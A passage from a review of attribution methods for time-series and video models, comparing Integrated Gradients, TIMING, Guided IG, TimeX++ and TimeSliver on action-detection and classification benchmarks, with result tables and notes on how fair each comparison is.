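| Output and test | Method | TriDet, THUMOS14 | TriDet, EPIC | ActionFormer, THUMOS14 | ActionFormer, EPIC |
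| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action class, removal | IG | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.667 | 0.593 |
| | TIMING | 0.621 | 0.410 | 0.638 | 0.405 |
| Start and end times, removal | IG | 0.356 | 0.136 | 0.434 | −0.024 |
| | TIMING | 0.439 | 0.221 | 0.451 | 0.179 |
| Start and end times, restoration | IG | 0.432 | 0.256 | 0.441 | 0.076 |
| | TIMING | 0.390 | 0.194 | 0.388 | 0.106 |

For the action class, TIMING scored below IG on every measure in the study. For start and end times, it was the best existing method on removal but mostly scored below IG on restoration. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the context each method uses. TIMING measures each step while most of the video is still real, and the removal test also starts from the real video.

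TIMING's poor result for the action class is probably due partly to its settings. Lan and colleagues used the defaults, which left many steps of short videos unscored, most often on EPIC-KITCHENS-100. Two videos were shorter than the segments. On THUMOS14, TIMING's removal scores for the action class are much closer to IG's. The study is therefore good evidence against using the default settings on other kinds of data, but weaker evidence against TIMING with suitable settings.

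The same study tested Guided IG, for which earlier evidence came mainly from images. It differed from IG by at most 0.006 on the correlation measures, so choosing the order by gradient size made almost no difference. Averaging over 32 random orders beat IG on every measure for both networks and both datasets, with removal correlations between 0.68 and 0.71 for the action class. Its improvement over IG was the most consistent in these comparisons, although the method's developers ran the test. It takes roughly 35 to 85 seconds per detection for the class score, which is much slower than TIMING.

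Pandey and colleagues tested plain IG but not TIMING or SWING in their main experiments. Their own method, TimeSliver, is a classifier that produces its own explanations. On four synthetic datasets, they used the area under the precision–recall curve to measure how well each method found the known important time points. On three real datasets, they used the retraining test described earlier. Higher scores are better in both tests.

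| Dataset | Random | IG | TimeX++ | TimeSliver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FreqSum | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| SeqComb, one variable | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| SeqComb, several variables | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| LowVar | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Sleep recordings, retraining | 62.7 | 83.2 | 74.1 | 84.0 |
| FordA machine faults, retraining | 73.9 | 93.7 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| Animal sounds, retraining | 67.9 | 63.7 | 73.2 | 74.3 |

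IG beats TimeX++ on sleep recordings and machine faults, which agrees with Jang and colleagues' finding that older gradient methods can outperform learned ones. But it does worse than a random ranking on animal sounds and far worse than TimeX++ on three of the synthetic datasets. Its results on LowVar vary greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.34.

TimeSliver beat IG on the synthetic data, but IG explained a convolutional network's predictions while TimeSliver explained its own. The two networks may rely on different parts of the series, so the result doesn't show that TimeSliver would explain an existing model better than IG. The comparison between IG and TimeX++ is fairer because both explained convolutional networks. Which of those two does better depends on the dataset and the test.
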